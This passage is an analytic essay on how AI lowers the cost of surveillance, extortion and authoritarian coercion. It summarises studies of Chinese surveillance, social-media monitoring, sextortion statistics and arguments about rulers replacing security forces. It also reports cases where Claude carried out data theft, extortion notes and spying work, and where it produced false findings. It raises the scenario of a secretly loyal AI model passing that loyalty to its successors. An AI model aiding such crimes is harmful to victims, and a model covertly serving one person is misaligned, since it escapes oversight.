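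Now that a model can do the reading, most of the remaining work is checking the results. Suppose 100 of the million people are organizing a protest, and the model flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Its list will contain 90 organizers and 9,999 other people. At ten minutes per name, checking one day's list takes about 1,680 hours, or a day's work for 210 officers. That is far fewer than 5,200, but still a sizeable department.

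Such prices matter most to those who could never have paid for human readers but can afford $108 a day, such as a provincial police chief or a large employer. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* casts doubt on mass persuasion but predicts that some of AI's greatest political effects will come from looser constraints on monitoring by organizations with less capacity.

### What digital surveillance did in China

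The best evidence on how surveillance technology changes a government's behaviour predates language models. Xu starts from the premise that every dictator can either discourage protest by providing welfare and public services to everyone or arrest the people most likely to organize it. Arrests are cheaper, but people who fear arrest hide their opinions, so the dictator may not know whom to arrest. If surveillance reveals who they are, we would expect him to arrest more people and spend less on welfare and public services for the rest.

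To test this, Xu compared counties in two groups of prefectures, the administrative areas above counties. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of China's Golden Shield by 2005, while some 280 had not. Spending on public security had followed similar trends in both groups before 2005, but afterwards it rose 11.6% more in counties where the first phase was complete. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year, gives 3.6%. Xu treats the two estimates as upper and lower bounds. Spending is an imperfect measure of repression, because some of the money may have gone on running the new system.

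Arrests are a better measure. In the project's second phase, the police installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts, in waves that took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Each pilot county had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than it otherwise would have had, when the average for all counties was 0.13. This nearly doubled the number but added only about 66 prisoners a year across all the pilot counties. That fits the theory, since a government that knows who the organizers are needs to arrest few people. The result also holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest.

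By 2017 the difference between pilot and other counties had disappeared. The police may already have arrested most dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide. Xu's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Spending on welfare and agriculture also grew more slowly where surveillance was in place, so it may have harmed people who were never arrested too.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that when unrest in a Chinese prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The study combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats against the authorities between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. One 2018 contract, from Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

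It was harder to find out whether the technology worked, because the police bought most of it where they expected unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether a protest happens but not how much equipment the police already own. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, certain local weather made unrest more likely. The researchers tested whether this weather led to less unrest where the police had bought more facial recognition.

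A one-standard-deviation increase in police facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on protests by a quarter, and a similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did facial recognition that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought. This suggests that the police prevented protests by identifying people, and that the effect was not just due to better government in the places with the technology.

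The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, though, and in average weather places with more of it had almost as much unrest as places with less. The technology may mainly have prevented protests so marginal that a thunderstorm could have stopped them, and it might do much less against people angry enough to march in the rain. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

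A year after the police bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The technology had apparently replaced some of the people who watch the streets.

### Monitoring speech in 2025 and 2026

China has since added language models to this system. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which would let the authorities follow conversations that few Chinese officials can understand. Other governments can buy similar tools. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to a summary quoted in *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (Schneier, 2025).

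In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that appeared to belong to people working for Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another was designing a system to compare travel bookings with police records and warn of the movements of Uyghurs and others considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built either tool.

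Democracies also monitor speech. Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (December 2025) described a request by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for contractors to watch social media round the clock. A year later, journalists at the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published details of the plan. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it covers "all social media activities" in real time and includes daily reports on "negative references to ICE". Contractors may also build profiles of people that include their locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). ICE says it wants to identify threats to its lawful work.

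These accounts do not establish that a language model will read what Americans write about the agency, although summarizing it daily by hand would be very expensive. *Stop the Chill* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and says that US agencies increasingly use AI to monitor protesters, students and journalists.

Claims about AI-enabled enforcement need checking, as one well-known case shows. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. But at a trial that July, an ICE official described a much more manual process. His analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from a website that lists people it accuses of hostility to Israel, and had written reports on perhaps 100 to 200. Activists had done much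 of the searching, and officers made the arrests. In September a federal judge ruled that the government had violated the students' and academics' right to free speech.

*Social Media* (2019), an overview of such programmes by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, says there is little evidence that monitoring social media helps the authorities find people who pose a safety risk. But even a programme that never finds a dangerous person can make critics afraid to speak, as fear of informers did in East Germany. For a student who has read about the arrests, the important difference between a democracy and a dictatorship is that a court may stop the government. That helps her only if the court rules before she leaves the country or stops speaking out.

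### Extortion by one person

Criminals who coerce people for money have also needed staff. Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organization's data and demand payment for returning it or keeping it secret. Internal chats leaked from one such gang, Conti, in 2022 showed that it had dozens of workers on regular salaries and a department for hiring more.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single operator had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped choose which data to take, analyzed victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote threatening notes tailored to each victim. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. The case is evidence of how much work one person could do with such a tool, but Anthropic did not say whether any of the victims paid.

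That November the company described a Chinese state-backed group that had used Claude to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and Claude's reports sometimes included false findings. An operator who relies on such reports could threaten to publish documents he does not have.

AI can also make a false threat more believable by copying a person's voice from a short recording. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners who heard a real voice and its AI clone took them for the same person about 80% of the time. In 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, told a US Senate committee that she had heard her daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a million-dollar ransom. Her daughter was safe on a skiing trip. DeStefano was certain she had heard her daughter's voice, but nobody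 has proved that the caller used a clone. Fake kidnappers were playing recordings of crying to parents long before voice cloning.

In sexual extortion, a criminal threatens to send intimate pictures of the victim to family or friends. Criminals used to need a real picture, which they usually obtained by posing as a romantic interest, but image generators can now fabricate one. In February 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky, Elijah Heacock, died by suicide after someone demanded $3,000 to keep a fabricated nude image of him private. The threat can work even when the victim knows the image is fake, because he may fear that others will believe it. If fakes become common enough, people may start to doubt real pictures too, which would weaken this kind of threat.

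Official statistics show that extortion is widespread but contain little information about AI's part in it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 86,415 complaints of extortion in 2024, with reported losses of $143 million. Nearly 55,000 complaints that year concerned sexual extortion, with losses of $33.5 million, or about $600 per complaint. Neither count separates out cases in which the criminal used AI. In its report for 2025, the centre counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, recording about 22,000, with losses of about $893 million out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime. Most of the AI-related losses came from fraud, especially fake investments. The count also relies on reports from victims, who may not recognize a good fake or may blame AI for an ordinary lie.

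The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images while screening data for training its models, so the increase does not mean that blackmail with fabricated pictures rose fifteenfold. In an analysis of earlier reports to the centre about financial sexual extortion, about one in ten victims said the image was fake in some way, counting only reports that explained where the image came from.

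Extortionists need some victims to notice and answer their threats, but they can profit from response rates that would be too low for a political campaign to succeed. If sending 10,000 threats costs $100, a single payment of $600 leaves a profit of $500.

### Rulers who no longer need people

A state can coerce people more severely than a blackmailer can because it can imprison them, but it needs police and guards to do so. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove the need for them, as does *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025).

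The argument begins with the fact that even a dictator cannot govern alone. He needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce what he taxes.

These people can also refuse, which according to Kulveit and colleagues restrains a government in two ways. It cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officers can also disobey particular orders. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the Justice Department left office rather than carry out President Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him.

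The example also shows how weak this restraint can be, since the third-ranking official dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. Rulers have usually found enough people willing to do terrible things. Refusal matters most when a government is already losing control, as East Germany's was when its secret police stopped obeying.

The argument then assumes that machines could do these people's jobs. Davidson and colleagues are considering AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and weapons design, together with robots that can fully replace soldiers. They said in April 2025 that this would require far more advanced systems than existed then. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

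Finally, the machines would have to obey the ruler. Developers could instead train them to follow the law and refuse illegal orders, but a head of state has real authority and can insist on obedience, especially in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country under threat that hurriedly buys robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, without settling which comes first. They also fear that the head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him and have it build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which might end up in the army.

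If all this happened, a ruler could enforce orders that no human force would carry out. Kulveit and colleagues add that he might not need taxpayers either. Governments funded by oil have less reason to bargain with their citizens, and a government funded by the profits of AI companies would be in a similar position. Protest would also lose some of its power. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) explains that nonviolent movements can win by getting a regime's supporters to defect, and that digital tools already give movements fewer opportunities to do this.

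A ruler can benefit from replacing only some of his security forces with AI. Suppose he needs 100,000 people to watch the population, keep files, guard buildings and break up protests, and only one in ten would shoot at a crowd. If AI takes over the work of 90,000, he can fill the remaining 10,000 posts with people who would shoot. Refusal to shoot could therefore become a much weaker check on his power before robot soldiers exist, provided he can tell who is willing.

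### Robots, errors, suppliers and crowds

The strongest limit on automated enforcement at present is that governments still need large numbers of people to impose anything harsher than digital punishments. Digital punishments such as Zhengzhou's red codes need hardly any staff, and they hurt people who depend on a phone to travel or pay. But a language model cannot physically detain anyone. Armed drones can kill, but they cannot search a flat, take a prisoner alive or guard a jail for years. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but robots cannot yet do these jobs.

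Errors protect people less than they seem to. In the example of the million people, an organizer had a 90% chance of being flagged and an innocent person only a 1% chance. If the police punished everyone on a single day's list, they would punish many innocent people, but people would still be much safer if they stayed out of politics. If the police did this every day and the errors fell on people at random, however, 97% of innocent people would be on a list at least once within a year, and obedience would no longer protect them. A threat works only if it spares those who comply, so a government that wants to rule by fear has to check some of the results or accept that it will miss more of its opponents.

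Suppliers can refuse too. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its services the next month, but the unit had reportedly already moved the data.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply chain risk and made an agreement with OpenAI, which said its contract contained similar limits. A ruler who replaces thousands of officials with AI would still depend on a few companies and their engineers, but one company is easier to threaten, buy or replace than a whole police force. A government that runs downloaded models on its own machines depends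 even less on AI companies, though it would still need a supplier for new chips.

Citizens can also use AI to translate reports of abuses for foreign journalists, find the relevant law or check thousands of leaked documents. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that models with strong hacking skills reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a country's politics, though plotters inside a government could use them just as well as its opponents. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) uses game theory to compare how much technology helps protesters with how much it helps a state prevent protests. It concludes that new technology may, on balance, strengthen authoritarian rule, although different assumptions in the model could reverse this result.

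Cameras that can identify people in a crowd give the state an advantage that is particularly hard for citizens to match. Large crowds used to protect the people in them, because the police could arrest only a few in an evening. If cameras identify 50,000 marchers, the police can let everyone go home and arrest 500 a day for the next hundred days, or block all their bank accounts at once. In 2019, protesters in Hong Kong wore masks and pulled down lampposts they suspected of containing cameras to avoid being identified, and in October the government banned masks at protests.
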